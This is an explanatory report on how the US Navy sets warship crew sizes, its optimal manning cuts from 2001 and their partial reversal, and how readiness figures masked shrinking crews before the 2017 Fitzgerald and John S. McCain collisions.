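# US Navy crew reductions and the 2017 Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collisions

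## How does the US Navy decide how many sailors a warship needs?

In the summer of 2017, two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in Asian waters, killing 17 sailors. The Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Honshu, Japan, on 17 June, killing seven of the destroyer's crew. The John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait on 21 August, killing ten of the destroyer's crew. Both destroyers were forward-deployed, meaning the Navy based them permanently abroad, and their home port was Yokosuka, Japan.

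From 2001, the Navy cut the crews of its destroyers and cruisers under a programme called optimal manning, and by 2017 it had only partly restored them. To judge whether the cuts contributed to the deaths, one has to know how the Navy decides how many sailors a destroyer needs, and why fewer are usually aboard.

Several bodies have investigated the collisions or studied Navy crewing. The Navy's public account of the two accidents is the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017); the Chief of Naval Operations kept the command investigations under legal privilege. The commander of Fleet Forces Command led an inquiry that also covered two other accidents from that year and examined training, equipment and crewing, published as the US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017). Richard Spencer, then Secretary of the Navy, also ordered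 a Strategic Readiness Review, in which an independent team examined 30 years of budgets, command arrangements and personnel policy, according to the US Navy's *Navy Releases Strategic Readiness Review* (2017). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determined a probable cause for each collision in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* and *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied crewing in general in *Military Readiness* (2010) and *Navy Force Structure* (2017), the second of which came out a month before the Fitzgerald's collision.

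### Who stands watch on a destroyer

The Fitzgerald had 315 people aboard on the night of its collision, by the NTSB's count, while the ACX Crystal, a cargo ship more than 200 feet longer, had 20. A destroyer needs a larger crew than a merchant ship because its sailors also have to operate missiles, guns and sonar, and to keep the ship afloat and fighting after damage, far from any shipyard. The layout of the bridge adds to the number. The US Navy's Comprehensive Review noted that two people can run the bridge of a modern cargo ship and four can run that of a cruise ship. Most Navy bridges have older layouts designed for relatively large teams.

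Part of the crew is always on watch. A watchstander is a sailor on duty at a station such as the helm, a lookout post or a radar console, typically for four to six hours before someone else takes over.

The crew steers the ship and decides its course from the bridge. The officer of the deck is responsible there for safe navigation, and a junior officer of the deck assists. When the officer of the deck wants to change speed, a conning officer gives the order aloud to the helmsman, who steers and can also work the throttles. In difficult conditions, a second sailor, the lee helmsman, may take over the throttles. A boatswain's mate of the watch supervises the enlisted sailors, quartermasters keep track of the ship's position, and lookouts watch the sea by eye.

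In the combat information center, sailors track radar and other sensor data and control the weapons. Operations specialists run the surveillance radars and keep the displays up to date, and fire controlmen operate the missile and gun systems. The center's watchstanders are also supposed to help with ordinary navigation by tracking each nearby vessel, working out how close it will pass, and warning the officer of the deck on the bridge if it will come too near. In traffic, the bridge and the center therefore watch the same ships by different means, but this protects the destroyer only if the two teams talk to each other.

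A station that must be staffed around the clock needs several sailors to cover the 168 hours in a week. Four sailors working three hours on and nine off each stand 42 hours of watch a week, while three working four on and eight off each stand 56. Losing one of four helmsmen can therefore add 14 hours to each remaining helmsman's week.

Off watch, the same people do everything else. They service engines, radars and weapons, clean and paint, load stores, run drills, and study for the qualifications they need before they can stand a watch. Senior sailors teach junior ones, which takes up the time of both. One crew does all this because the ship needs so many people in battle. At general quarters, the highest state of readiness, a ship must be able to perform all its offensive and defensive functions at once for up to 24 hours, and nearly everyone aboard has a station. A crew large enough for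 that has people to spare on an ordinary day, so the Navy gives them the rest of the ship's work.

Crews still have a lot of work in port. They no longer stand navigation watches, but they have to guard the ship against terrorist attack. The leaders of 11 ships, interviewed by GAO's auditors for the 2010 report, consistently said that guard duty had grown and that repair workshops ashore had shrunk, leaving more of the maintenance to the crews. Fewer sailors are there to share the work, because many take leave or go on courses while the ship is in port.

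### Four steps from workload to crew

The Navy bases a ship's crew size on its workload. Analysts from the Navy Manpower Analysis Center go aboard to determine what tasks the ship's missions require and who should do each one. They compare the workload at general quarters with the workload in the less intense state a ship maintains on deployment, when it mans enough of its systems to meet a possible threat, and use whichever is greater. The center repeats these studies at least every five years.

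The Navy's analysts base the size of a ship's crew on the work they count. For many years they counted only work at sea, so guard duty and repairs in port did not affect crew size. The Navy assumed that a ship always has less to do in port, but GAO found in 2010 that it had never tested this assumption. The Navy changed the rule in January 2019, and its analysts must now consider work in port as well.

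A computer model then calculates how many sailors are needed, essentially by dividing the week's workload by the hours each sailor has available for it. Those hours come from the Navy Standard Workweek, which is the time the Navy assumes each sailor can work per week after setting aside time for sleep, meals and other needs. The model also adds one allowance for time lost to fatigue, the environment and interruptions, and another for fetching tools and manuals and walking to the job.

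A hypothetical ship with 14,000 hours of work a week needs 200 sailors if each can work 70 hours. Adding 10 percent to the work for delays raises the requirement to 220. If each sailor can instead work 80 hours, with no allowance for delays, the same work requires only 175. The Navy's actual model is more detailed and calculates the most efficient mix of skills and ranks. It covers only enlisted sailors, since the Navy sets officer numbers without a workload analysis. Its results are similarly sensitive to assumptions about the work and the hours available. When the Navy reassessed the workweek and other factors after 2017, the requirement for its main class of destroyer rose by 32 sailors, or about 10 percent, according to GAO's follow-up to the 2017 audit.

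A ship's requirement is the number of sailors it needs according to the Navy's workload model. Under the US Navy's *Navy Total Force Manpower Policies and Procedures* (2011), this must be the minimum that can do the job effectively, which leaves little room for illness or absence. The workweek used to calculate the requirement is only a planning figure. It does not restrict the hours a captain may set, and the Navy does not intend it as the limit of what a sailor can endure.

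Officials then decide how much of the workload to pay for. A requirement that the Navy agrees to fund becomes an authorized position, also called a billet. Under the US Navy's manpower instruction, authorized positions may be fewer than requirements but never more. The Navy recruits, trains and assigns sailors only for authorized positions, so an unfunded requirement never appears as a vacancy. Officials may also start from the wrong number. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) found that the requirements in the Navy's official database were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than those Navy analysts had validated.

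Finally, the Navy has to fill the positions. Six times a year, it advertises open jobs to enlisted sailors who are due to move. The sailors apply, the commanders of the units rank them, and officials called detailers decide who gets each job. There are generally fewer sailors to assign than authorized positions, partly because some sailors are unfit or unavailable for administrative reasons. Some sailors who get a job miss the course for it because the school's dates do not match theirs, so they have to learn on board. GAO held 14 group discussions with enlisted sailors from seven ships, and in every one, sailors described working with colleagues who lacked adequate training. These accounts come from a few ships, so they do not show how common the problem is across the fleet.

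The Navy's figure for personnel "current onboard" can overstate how many sailors a ship has available, because it includes people who are away on courses, under medical restrictions or on loan to the Army and Marine Corps. When a gap threatens a mission, commanders can arrange to borrow a sailor from another unit for up to 179 days, but this leaves the other unit short.

In 2001, before the cuts took hold, the average destroyer had a requirement of 324 enlisted sailors, according to GAO. The Navy funded 292 positions and assigned 290 people, so nearly all of the shortfall came from the funding decision. None of these numbers accounts for the work in port that the analysts had left out. Ships can also have more sailors than funded positions. In 2004 the average cruiser had 347 enlisted sailors for 308 authorized positions, because the Navy had cut the positions and was waiting for the people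 in them to move on.

The Navy tracks the result with two percentages. Fill is the number of sailors aboard as a percentage of the positions the ship has to fill. Fit counts only sailors with the right skill and seniority. The Navy sorts enlisted sailors by seniority into three pay bands, called apprentice, journeyman and supervisor. A ship that put ten recruits in ten jobs meant for experienced technicians would have perfect fill but very poor fit in those jobs. Both percentages also depend on whether the Navy divides by the ship's authorized positions or by its full requirement. In 2001, the average destroyer had people for 99 percent of its authorized positions but just under 90 percent of its requirement.

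### Three kinds of standard

People in and around the Navy use "standard" to mean several different things, and changing one does not necessarily change the others.

A planning standard is a number used in the crew-size model, such as the length of the workweek or an allowance for lost time. If the Navy changes a standard, the required crew size changes even if the work aboard the ship stays the same.

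A readiness threshold is the score at which the Navy reports a ship as adequately crewed, trained or equipped, so lowering one lets more ships count as ready without adding sailors. In 2017 the Navy's crewing standard for deploying ships was 95 percent fill and 92 percent fit. Congress has since required the Navy to notify the defense committees when a ship spends more than 14 days of a quarter below 90 percent fill or 87 percent fit.

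For training, the Navy relies on certification, a formal finding that a crew has shown it can perform a type of mission or task, such as navigation. In 2017, cruisers and destroyers based in Japan followed a 24-month certification cycle. If a ship's certification lapsed, headquarters could still send it to sea after its crew drew up a plan describing the risk and how to reduce it.

An operating standard is a rule about how the crew must run the ship, such as which stations it must man, what a sailor must know before standing watch, or when the officer of the deck must call the captain. Of the three kinds of standard, it most directly affects the risk of collision. It also affects the first step of the crewing process, because every station the crew must man adds to the workload. If the Navy decides that a ship can do without a lookout, the requirement falls and, in time, so does the size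 of the crew. A crew can also stop following a standard without any change to the written rule. The US Navy's Comprehensive Review found that departures from procedure or accepted practice contributed directly to all four of the 2017 accidents it examined.

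## What was optimal manning, and why was it abandoned?

Optimal manning was a Navy programme to run existing ships with smaller crews. The Navy tested it on a few ships from 2001, extended it to several classes between 2002 and 2006, and began to reverse it in 2011. The programme affected the first step of the crewing process, which is counting the work to be done.

### The budget motive

The Navy wanted smaller crews mainly to save money. A panel of academics, industry engineers and retired naval officers set out the reasoning in the Naval Research Advisory Committee's *Optimized Surface Ship Manning* (2000). The Navy's budget had fallen by 40 percent since 1985, while the cost of operating and supporting the fleet had stayed almost constant, leaving less for new ships. Operation and support made up 70 percent of a ship's lifetime cost, and personnel made up 51 percent of that, or more than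 a third of the total. The panel concluded that the Navy had to reduce crews to pay for a modern fleet.

The panel defined the optimal crew as the one that minimizes total cost for a ship of a given capability. Costs rise with a smaller crew because the Navy has to buy machinery to do the missing sailors' work, and with a larger one because it pays people it does not need. Removing sailors without replacing their work also saves on pay, but it does not fit this definition because the ship can then do less.

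Trials of smaller crews had begun in 1996 with a programme called Smart Ship. The Navy fitted the cruiser Yorktown with more automated systems, changed its routines, and ran it with 15 percent fewer people. Under one new routine, called "core/flex" watchstanding, the ship kept a small core team on watch and called up extra sailors when needed, instead of rotating three or four full watch teams. The panel thought that new procedures could matter as much as new technology. That made smaller crews attractive for older ships, since a new procedure costs far less than a refit.

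The Naval Research Advisory Committee panel also described what smaller crews had required elsewhere. British and Dutch frigates had crews 30 to 40 percent smaller than the previous generation's, but their designers had worked out from the start which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Upgrades to existing ships in NATO navies had typically cut crews by only 10 to 15 percent over several decades. Foreign navies had also moved much routine maintenance ashore to contractors, and Britain's shore organisation took five years to adapt to its new frigate. The panel warned that ships with small crews would generally need more support from shore.

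### What "optimal" was supposed to mean

The Navy adopted the term "optimal manning" in a 1999 training strategy for the surface fleet. It defined an optimally manned ship as one with just the right number of people to perform all its missions. *Impact of Manning and Infrastructure Initiatives on the Surface Navy* (Rodney, Bowes and colleagues, 2009), a study by CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, reproduces the definition. The Navy also wrote in the strategy that "optimal manning is not minimum manning", because designers would build the ship around its crew "from the keel up".

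The strategy set two conditions, because a small crew has nobody spare to cover for a vacancy or to do a new sailor's work while they learn. Sailors had to arrive already trained, and the Navy had to keep every position on a ship filled throughout the cycle of training, deployment and maintenance.

The Navy then applied the idea to ships it had designed for larger crews and did not meet the condition on training either. Rodney and colleagues compared the specialist skills each ship needed with the skills that sailors aboard had been assigned to use. In March 2009, most classes of ship had about 68 percent of the skills they needed. A stricter Navy count, which also considered rank and occupation, gave about 58 percent. The 68 percent figure had been roughly the same before the cuts, but optimal manning depended on raising it to 100.

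At a conference in June 2001, the Navy set ground rules for testing smaller crews. The trials had to preserve each ship's missions and capabilities, maintain the improvements the Navy had made in sailors' quality of life, and "add no risk to ship's safety".

### The Milius and Mobile Bay trials

The Navy ran trials in the Atlantic with ships from the battle group of the aircraft carrier George Washington, and in the Pacific with the destroyer Milius, the cruiser Mobile Bay and the amphibious assault ship Boxer. The Milius had the most extensive trial, which Rodney and colleagues date from June 2001 to October 2002. GAO dates the start of the cruiser and destroyer trials to October 2001.

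The Navy asked the crew of the Milius for ideas to streamline every part of shipboard life, including watches, maintenance, painting, training and administration. Most of the suggestions were inexpensive changes to policy, procedure or technology, and the ship tried many of them during the experiment. The Navy judged that the Milius performed satisfactorily with 235 enlisted sailors, over a fifth fewer than the 2002 average of 303 for destroyers of its type.

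Analysts also studied individual jobs and tasks on the Milius and the Mobile Bay to check that smaller crews would not harm the ships' capabilities. GAO criticised other parts of the crew reductions but accepted that the Navy had based this part on analysis. However, the analysts had considered only work at sea.

After the trials, the Navy eliminated the port and starboard lookouts in typical conditions at sea. It also merged some watch stations, giving one sailor tasks that several had shared. Manning two lookout stations around the clock takes 336 hours a week, nearly the full workload of five sailors working 70 hours each. Without the lookouts, the ship relied more on its radars and on bridge watchstanders who had other duties.

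The trials could show whether a smaller crew could operate a ship for a year or so, but serious accidents are too rare for the trials to have shown whether the ground rule on safety had been met. GAO counted at most three accidents of the most serious kind per year across all the Navy's cruisers and destroyers from 2001 to 2009, so a trial on one cruiser and one destroyer could easily pass without an accident even if the risk had doubled.

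The Milius trial was also too short to reveal slow damage to equipment. Vice Admiral Kevin McCoy, who ran the Navy's ship engineering and maintenance command, told a hearing in July 2011 that the Navy can neglect maintenance early in a ship's life and see no effect until years later, because it builds spare capacity into its ships (House Armed Services Committee, *How Does the Navy Get Ready, and Where Are We Today?*, 2012).

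### How much the crews shrank

In March 2004, the Navy applied the results of the trials to its cruisers and destroyers. It also cut the crews of frigates and several classes of amphibious ship. Over the same period, it lengthened the standard workweek and reduced other allowances in its crew-size model. The figures below, which are GAO's averages for enlisted sailors, reflect both changes. The number of officers barely changed.

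| Enlisted sailors per ship | 2001 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer: requirement | 324 | 259 | −20% |
| Destroyer: authorized positions | 292 | 251 | −14% |
| Destroyer: sailors assigned | 290 | 240 | −17% |
| Cruiser: requirement | 383 | 301 | −21% |
| Cruiser: authorized positions | 345 | 295 | −14% |
| Cruiser: sailors assigned | 342 | 291 | −15% |

The average destroyer therefore lost 50 enlisted sailors, about one in six. Rodney and colleagues found a larger fall, 21 to 23 percent depending on the version of the destroyer, because they measured from 2002, when destroyers had more sailors than funded positions. Between 2002 and March 2009, frigates lost 14 percent of their enlisted crews and large amphibious assault ships 13 percent. Dock landing ships, which carry marines and their landing craft, lost only 6 or 7 percent.

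Crews shrank slowly because sailors whose positions the Navy had cut usually stayed until the end of their tours. The cuts therefore did not take full effect until 2008, four years after the main decision on cruisers and destroyers. Anyone who looked for harm in 2005 or 2006 would have been studying ships that still had many of the sailors whose positions had been cut.

Other decisions also reduced crews. From 2003 to 2007, the Navy moved two-thirds of its shipboard personnel clerks ashore, which removed three positions from the average destroyer. It also lent sailors to the Army and Marine Corps for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. These loans took about 1 percent of enlisted sailors from surface ships, but Navy policy exempted ships based in Japan. Rodney and colleagues confirmed that the destroyers based abroad in the western Pacific, including the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, lost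 no sailors to the loans in fiscal year 2008.

### Fewer experienced sailors and smaller repair shops

The Navy had planned to cut 74 enlisted positions from the earliest version of the destroyer, 66 of them in the four lowest of the nine enlisted grades. Only four were to come from the fifth grade, made up of petty officers with some years of experience. But by March 2009, the average ship had lost 14 people in that grade because the Navy did not have enough petty officers to fill the remaining jobs.

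These destroyers had more beginners than planned and too few people in the pay grades just above them. The average ship had 57 sailors in the lowest three pay grades for 45 authorized positions, 55 in the fourth for 66 positions, and 65 in the fifth for 76. The ship's fill, which compares the total number of sailors with the total number of authorized positions, would not show this imbalance.

In 2007, the Navy also began to lower the rank attached to thousands of jobs, because its pay budget could not cover the seniority it had authorized. The first phase downgraded more than 17,000 positions, 4,768 of them in the surface force. Most of the surface-force downgrades were on amphibious ships, and relatively few were on destroyers. Some officers worried that the downgraded jobs would go to sailors even more junior than the new ranks required, because the Navy's assignment rules allowed a sailor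 one grade too junior to fill a job. A job downgraded from the sixth grade to the fifth might then go to someone in the fourth. Rodney and colleagues did not have the data to tell whether this was happening.

The Navy was also shrinking the shore workshops that helped crews with repairs. In 2004 and 2005, it merged them into regional maintenance centres, at first without reducing their staff. In 2006, it decided to replace 2,214 military positions in the centres with civilians and contractors, expecting the civilian staff to be more skilled and efficient. It restored 126 of the positions the following year, leaving a net cut of 2,088, according to the Navy's written answers in the House Armed Services Committee's *Fleet Readiness* (2010).

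When the Navy removed the workshop help that smaller crews were supposed to rely on, it also removed a source of the skilled sailors those crews needed. Sailors had practised their trades in the workshops between tours at sea. In most years before 2008, 500 to 600 sailors, most of them experienced petty officers, moved from the workshops to surface ships. In 2008, only 309 did. Since a tour at sea lasts at least three years, a fall of 200 or more a year eventually leaves the fleet short of at least 600 people with that experience.

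### Computer discs instead of a classroom

New officers used to spend six months at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, before joining their first ship. They studied navigation, communications, ship handling, maintenance and engineering, and practised on simulators and small patrol craft. In January 2003, the Navy abolished the course and gave new officers six computer discs to work through aboard ship. After completing the discs and earning certain watch qualifications, they went to Newport for three weeks of more advanced training. Officials told GAO that the new system saved about $50 million a year.

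The Navy also relied more on computers to train enlisted sailors. In August 2004, it replaced the separate introductory courses at eight engineering schools with a common course, taught partly on computers and partly by instructors. The average time to finish fell from 101 days to 71.

Some of the evidence on computer-based training was favourable. In a one-off experiment, the Navy taught one group of engineering students under the old curriculum and another under the new, then tested both. The group on the new curriculum remembered more. An earlier CNA study had found that sailors who learned on computers in introductory schools did no worse in advanced schools or in their later careers.

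Rodney and colleagues also doubted that computer-based teaching explained the complaints about poor repair work. Sailors learn to maintain specific equipment mainly in the advanced schools, which had hardly adopted it. Even in the introductory schools, instructors and laboratories still provided 62 percent of the training.

Leaders of 11 ships told GAO that sailors and officers trained on computers needed more teaching when they came aboard, and that smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. Many senior enlisted sailors said they were closely supervising or doing work that juniors had once done alone. The Naval Inspector General, who investigates problems within the service, heard similar complaints in a 2009 study and found that students mainly wanted to finish quickly.

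The two sides were largely measuring different things. The engineering test was a written test of knowledge soon after the course, while the ships' leaders judged whether people could do the job. The favourable studies concerned enlisted sailors, so they do not show that discs could replace a classroom course for the officers who would take charge of a bridge. GAO could not resolve the disagreement by checking how long people took to qualify for their watches, because cruisers and destroyers had submitted only 6 percent of the required monthly data in 2005 and 69 percent in 2009, and the Navy had no figures from before the change.

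Admiral John Harvey, then head of Fleet Forces Command and responsible for the readiness of the surface fleet, told the House Armed Services Committee in July 2010 that the officers' discs were "a flat-out failure". But he did not miss the old course, which he thought had stretched six weeks of work over six months. He thought that computer-based training had real advantages for the sailors who maintain missile and gun systems, but that the Navy had set the standard too low and provided too little practice.

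The Navy had begun to correct the officers' training before Harvey testified. In 2008 it created a three-week introductory course, which relied on volunteer instructors and was available in Yokosuka and several American ports. By mid-2010 the course lasted four weeks, still much shorter than the one the Navy had abolished in 2003.

### Why the Navy changed course

In April 2008, Navy inspectors found the cruiser Chosin and the destroyer Stout unfit for combat because of their physical condition. That November, Rear Admiral Quinn, the deputy commander of the surface force, warned the Chief of Naval Operations that the accumulated cuts to crews, training and repair were causing problems. His command asked CNA to check whether the data supported officers' reports.

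Rodney and colleagues found that destroyer crews' repair workload had grown by 75 percent in about ten years and had doubled per sailor. Crews were postponing more work, though mostly the lowest-priority tasks. The researchers saw some evidence that the cuts together had reduced readiness, but they could not separate the effect of smaller crews from that of the other cuts because the Navy had made them all at about the same time.

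Sailors told GAO that destroyers with smaller crews could take on supplies at only one station while sailing beside another ship, instead of two as before. The two ships therefore had to spend longer in a dangerous position close together. Crews also said they could no longer prepare for a major inspection without borrowing people from other ships and from shore.

In August 2009, Harvey and the commander of the Pacific Fleet appointed a panel under Philip Balisle, a retired vice admiral who had run the Navy's ship engineering and maintenance command. Harvey, writing as JCHjr in *Surface Force Readiness* (2010) on his command's blog, explained that they did so because they already suspected that two decades of savings on crews, training and maintenance had damaged readiness and would shorten the ships' lives. The panel confirmed this in its February 2010 report.

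The panel mainly criticized the Navy's priorities. It concluded that "the effort to derive efficiencies has overtaken our culture of effectiveness", according to press coverage reposted by the blogger cdrsalamander (2010). It also considered the surface fleet's condition well below what long operations at sea required, and still getting worse. Because the commanders had told the panel what they suspected, its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would have been. But CNA's data and GAO's interviews suggested the same.

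Harvey told the House Armed Services Committee he thought it had happened because the Navy planned changes to crews, maintenance and budgets separately, each based on assumptions about other things, and carried on when those assumptions proved wrong. Optimal manning, for example, assumed vigorous support from shore. Harvey had seen the same mistake in the late 1970s, as a junior officer on a new frigate with a deliberately small crew. When he took a list of repairs to the workshop that was supposed to help, the staff laughed at him and told him to do the work himself.

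Harvey also contrasted surface ships with submarines and aircraft, which the Navy had managed more strictly. A serious maintenance mistake can bring down a plane or prevent a submarine from surfacing, but a neglected destroyer can usually still sail, and the Navy was under constant pressure to send ships wherever regional commanders wanted them. Harvey had been an admiral for most of the period and included himself in the criticism, which makes his account more credible.

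Harvey proposed moving sailors to where they were most needed, without enlarging the Navy. He thought 324,000 sailors were about right for the planned fleet of 313 ships. Destroyers and cruisers would get more of the technicians who operate and maintain their weapons. The surface fleet had to compete for people with other parts of the Navy, including its special operations and cyber forces. Harvey expected to reverse the readiness trends within two years if Congress kept up the funding.

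In its formal response to GAO's 2010 report, the Navy agreed to re-examine optimal manning and acknowledged that some of the expected reductions in workload had never materialised. It had cut crews on the assumption that this work would disappear.

### The partial recovery by 2017

Admiral Jonathan Greenert, the Navy's second most senior officer, announced the reversal on 12 January 2011. He told the Surface Navy Association that the Navy had "taken too much risk in things like optimal manning" and would rebuild the crews of the surface fleet, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Head count* (2011). Harvey and his Pacific counterpart also set up a council of senior officers to make sure the Navy acted on the Balisle panel's findings. Harvey, writing as JCHjr in *Fleet Readiness Review Panel* (2011), reported significant progress that May but said much remained to be done.

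The Navy restored the workshops slowly. In June 2011, it reopened some of those it had closed at Mayport, Florida. For 2012, it requested another 200 military and 385 civilian positions across all the regional centres, according to its answers to the House Armed Services Committee. The 200 military positions would have replaced fewer than one in ten of the military positions it had cut.

The Navy had concentrated on the number of sailors aboard, but it also began to pay more attention to fit, meaning whether sailors had the right skills and experience for their jobs. It told Congress in 2011 that fit had risen from just above 60 percent to about 70 percent in a year, towards a target of 85 percent. The 1999 strategy had called for fully trained crews from the start.

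GAO later examined readiness data from January 2008 to March 2012, the two years before and after the Balisle report. It found that the condition of ships varied by type and advised the Navy to comprehensively assess the risks of its new maintenance strategy. The Defense Department agreed only in part, because it thought its existing assessments were sufficient.

GAO examined crew sizes again in *Navy Force Structure* (May 2017), which treated 2003 to 2012 as the optimal manning period. It found that the total cost of operating and supporting ships rose over those years, as did the maintenance backlog. The Navy saved on personnel, but for most classes of ship, higher maintenance costs offset the savings. Navy officials attributed the higher costs partly to smaller crews and partly to other causes, such as longer deployments. The finding therefore does not prove that the cuts cost more than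 they saved, but it does show that the Navy did not get the lower running costs it had sought from them.

By mid-2017, the Navy had restored only part of what it had cut, though some destroyers had gained sailors since 2009. The Fitzgerald had 315 people aboard, of whom only a few dozen would have been officers, so it had well over the 240 enlisted sailors of the average destroyer in 2009. But the Navy still calculated crew requirements using the longer workweek it had adopted in 2002 and didn't count work in port, so even a ship that met its requirement might not have had enough people for its work.

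## How could crews shrink while the readiness figures looked good?

The average destroyer lost about one in six of its enlisted sailors between 2001 and 2009, but the Navy's official crewing scores improved over roughly the same period. The scores compared the number of sailors aboard with the number of positions the Navy had funded, and the Navy had cut both. It had also reduced the required crew size, partly by changing the calculations in the model it used to set that requirement.

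### The model changes of February 2002

In February 2002, a manpower division on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations told the Navy Manpower Analysis Center to change three planning standards. According to GAO, the changes were meant to lower the requirements the model produced.

| Planning standard | What it stands for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy Standard Workweek | Hours of watches and other productive work per sailor per week | 67 | 70 |
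| Productivity allowance | Extra time for fatigue, personal needs, the environment and unavoidable interruptions | 20% | 2–8% |
| Make-ready and put-away allowance | Extra time for fetching and returning tools, manuals and materials, and for getting to and from the job | 30% | 15% |

On paper, the longer workweek did not reduce sleep. *Inside the Black Box* (Moore, Hattiangadi and colleagues, 2002), a CNA study of the crewing process, lists the old workweek's allowances as 56 hours for sleep, 14 for meals, 17 for personal needs and free time, and 7 for "service diversion", which is roughly administration. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Shorten Navy Work Week*, Captain Cordle, a retired commander of a destroyer and a cruiser, gives the same figures for sleep, meals and personal time in the new workweek, but only 4 hours for administration. For a sailor who spends 56 hours a week on watch,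 the change therefore raised the time for all other work from 11 hours to 14.

The productivity allowance dated from the late 1960s, when the Navy combined 15 percent for personal needs and fatigue with 5 percent for delays. By 2002 the Navy no longer had a record of the study behind it. Moore and colleagues found nothing odd in the old allowances, given how strenuous work on a ship is, but recommended new studies because experts disagree about how much working time is lost to fatigue. According to a textbook they cited, industry usually allows 5 to 7 percent for personal needs alone, such as going to the toilet or getting a drink, which is more than the bottom of the Navy's new range.

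### A worked example

Consider a hypothetical ship with 15,000 hours of work a week. The figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the make-ready and put-away allowance, which applies only to preventive maintenance. With a productivity allowance of 20 percent and a 67-hour week, the ship needs about 269 sailors:

15,000 × 1.20 / 67 ≈ 269

With an allowance of 5 percent, near the middle of the new range, and a 70-hour week, it needs 225:

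15,000 × 1.05 / 70 = 225

The requirement falls by 44 sailors, or 16 percent, although the crew has the same tasks and equipment as before. The longer workweek alone would remove about 12 sailors. Cordle, a former director of manpower for the Atlantic surface force, also estimated that it removed about 12 from a real destroyer.

The example exaggerates the effect of the productivity allowance by applying it to all the work. On real ships, the 20 percent allowance made up only 6 percent of the total workload, so it must have applied to less than a third of the work. Moore and colleagues tested the standards in a simulation of the Navy's model, starting from a destroyer with 333 enlisted positions. A 71-hour week alone reduced the requirement to 326, and a 5 percent productivity allowance alone reduced it to 327. Cutting the make-ready and put-away allowance from 30 to 20 percent removed 74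 positions across 42 ships, or fewer than two per ship.

These effects are small because the Navy can only cut whole positions. If two sailors share a specialised job, the Navy has to eliminate 134 hours of work a week to cut both positions under the old workweek. Specialised work usually takes up only a small part of each sailor's week, so eliminating all of it may not be enough to cut even one position.

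The simulated savings total about 15 positions per destroyer, less than a quarter of the 65-position drop in the average requirement between 2001 and 2009. The comparison is rough because the simulation changed one standard at a time and did not use exactly the values the Navy adopted. GAO did not separate the effect of the new standards from that of optimal manning, but the simulation suggests that most of the reduction came from cutting watches and other tasks, and that the new standards contributed a smaller share.

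### Fitting the requirement to the budget

Navy officials told GAO that they had changed the standards to lower requirements to the number of positions already funded. They thought the requirements for cruisers and destroyers were too high because these ships had always operated with fewer people than the model required.

Their view had some support. GAO itself had suggested in 1986 that the Navy's process overstated requirements, and several of the model's assumptions were decades old. But a ship can operate with too few people if they work longer hours or leave some work undone, so the Navy would have had to measure the work to show that the requirement was too high. GAO found no evidence that the Navy had done the job analysis or engineering studies its own instruction called for.

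The officials also cited a January 2001 CNA study, which had found that the 67-hour week could be longer. GAO's auditors found that the study used workload data from a single ship, and that it advised the Navy not to use its results to lengthen the workweek on other ships.

Navy rules excluded cost and the supply of sailors from the calculation of requirements. Moore and colleagues thought this made crewing less efficient, because planners never weighed the cost of a position against its benefit. But it also meant that the Navy had separate figures for the sailors it needed and those it could afford. In 2001, the average destroyer's requirement exceeded its funded positions by 32. By 2004 the difference was five, and on cruisers it had disappeared. The Navy had narrowed the gap on destroyers by cutting the requirement by 34, while funded positions also fell by seven.

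The Naval Audit Service, the Navy's internal auditor, examined the new standards in August 2005 and found that the Navy had not based them on verifiable analysis or data. In response, the Navy's personnel office said it had requested funding for CNA to study the workweek formally in fiscal year 2006. As of April 2010, GAO had found no evidence that anyone had done the study.

### The shrinking denominator

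The Navy reported readiness through the Status of Resources and Training System, which included scores for personnel and equipment. Rodney and colleagues found in 2009 that the average personnel scores of surface ships had improved since the start of the decade. They called the system "a crude measure of readiness" and explained that cutting positions could hide a loss of people.

Over several years, the number of authorized positions on a destroyer had fallen from 289 to 247. A destroyer with 240 enlisted sailors was therefore 97 percent crewed, which earned an excellent score. With the original 289 positions, the same ship would have been only 83 percent crewed.

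GAO's averages for all destroyers, which differ slightly from CNA's, show the same effect against the requirement. The percentages below follow from those averages.

| Average destroyer | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlisted sailors assigned | 290 | 307 | 262 | 240 |
| As share of that year's authorized positions | 99% | 108% | 105% | 96% |
| As share of that year's requirement | 90% | 106% | 99% | 93% |
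| As share of the 2001 requirement | 90% | 95% | 81% | 74% |

The average destroyer had 50 fewer sailors in 2009 than in 2001, but it was closer to meeting its requirement. The last row overstates the shortage because optimal manning had removed some of the work that the 2001 requirement covered. A fair figure for 2009 is probably between 74 and 93 percent.

The Navy also did not raise its readiness thresholds for personnel when it introduced optimal manning, although the plan depended on keeping every position filled. A destroyer with 240 sailors for 247 positions still received an excellent score.

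The crewing data also had problems that better arithmetic would not have fixed. In December 2018, GAO was still warning that the Navy's tracking of fill and fit ignored sailors' experience and might miscount who was aboard, according to Navy Times' *Navy improving 7th Fleet but sailors work 100 hour weeks lack sleep* (2018).

Some measures outside the personnel scores did get worse. Rodney and colleagues found that the number of unresolved equipment failures per ship was stable from 1998 to 2006 and then rose sharply. Results in air-defense exercises had also declined. Among cruisers, destroyers and frigates, equipment failures in the least serious category rose as crews shrank, with a correlation of −0.87. But this is weak evidence that smaller crews caused the failures, because the calculation used only nine observations and could not rule out the effect of the other cuts.

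Inspection results were harder to interpret. Navy inspectors found only one of 59 cruisers and destroyers unfit for sustained combat from 2003 to 2007, then six of 26 in 2008 and 2009. GAO considered the numbers too small to establish a trend. Crews also borrowed sailors to help them prepare, which may have made the results look better.

### Which standards the Navy lowered

The Navy formally relaxed its planning standards in 2002, and it relaxed operating standards when it dropped the lookouts and merged other watch stations. It could still say that it had kept its standards while cutting crews, because the readiness thresholds stayed the same and the ground rules for the 2001 trials allowed no reduction in a ship's capability.

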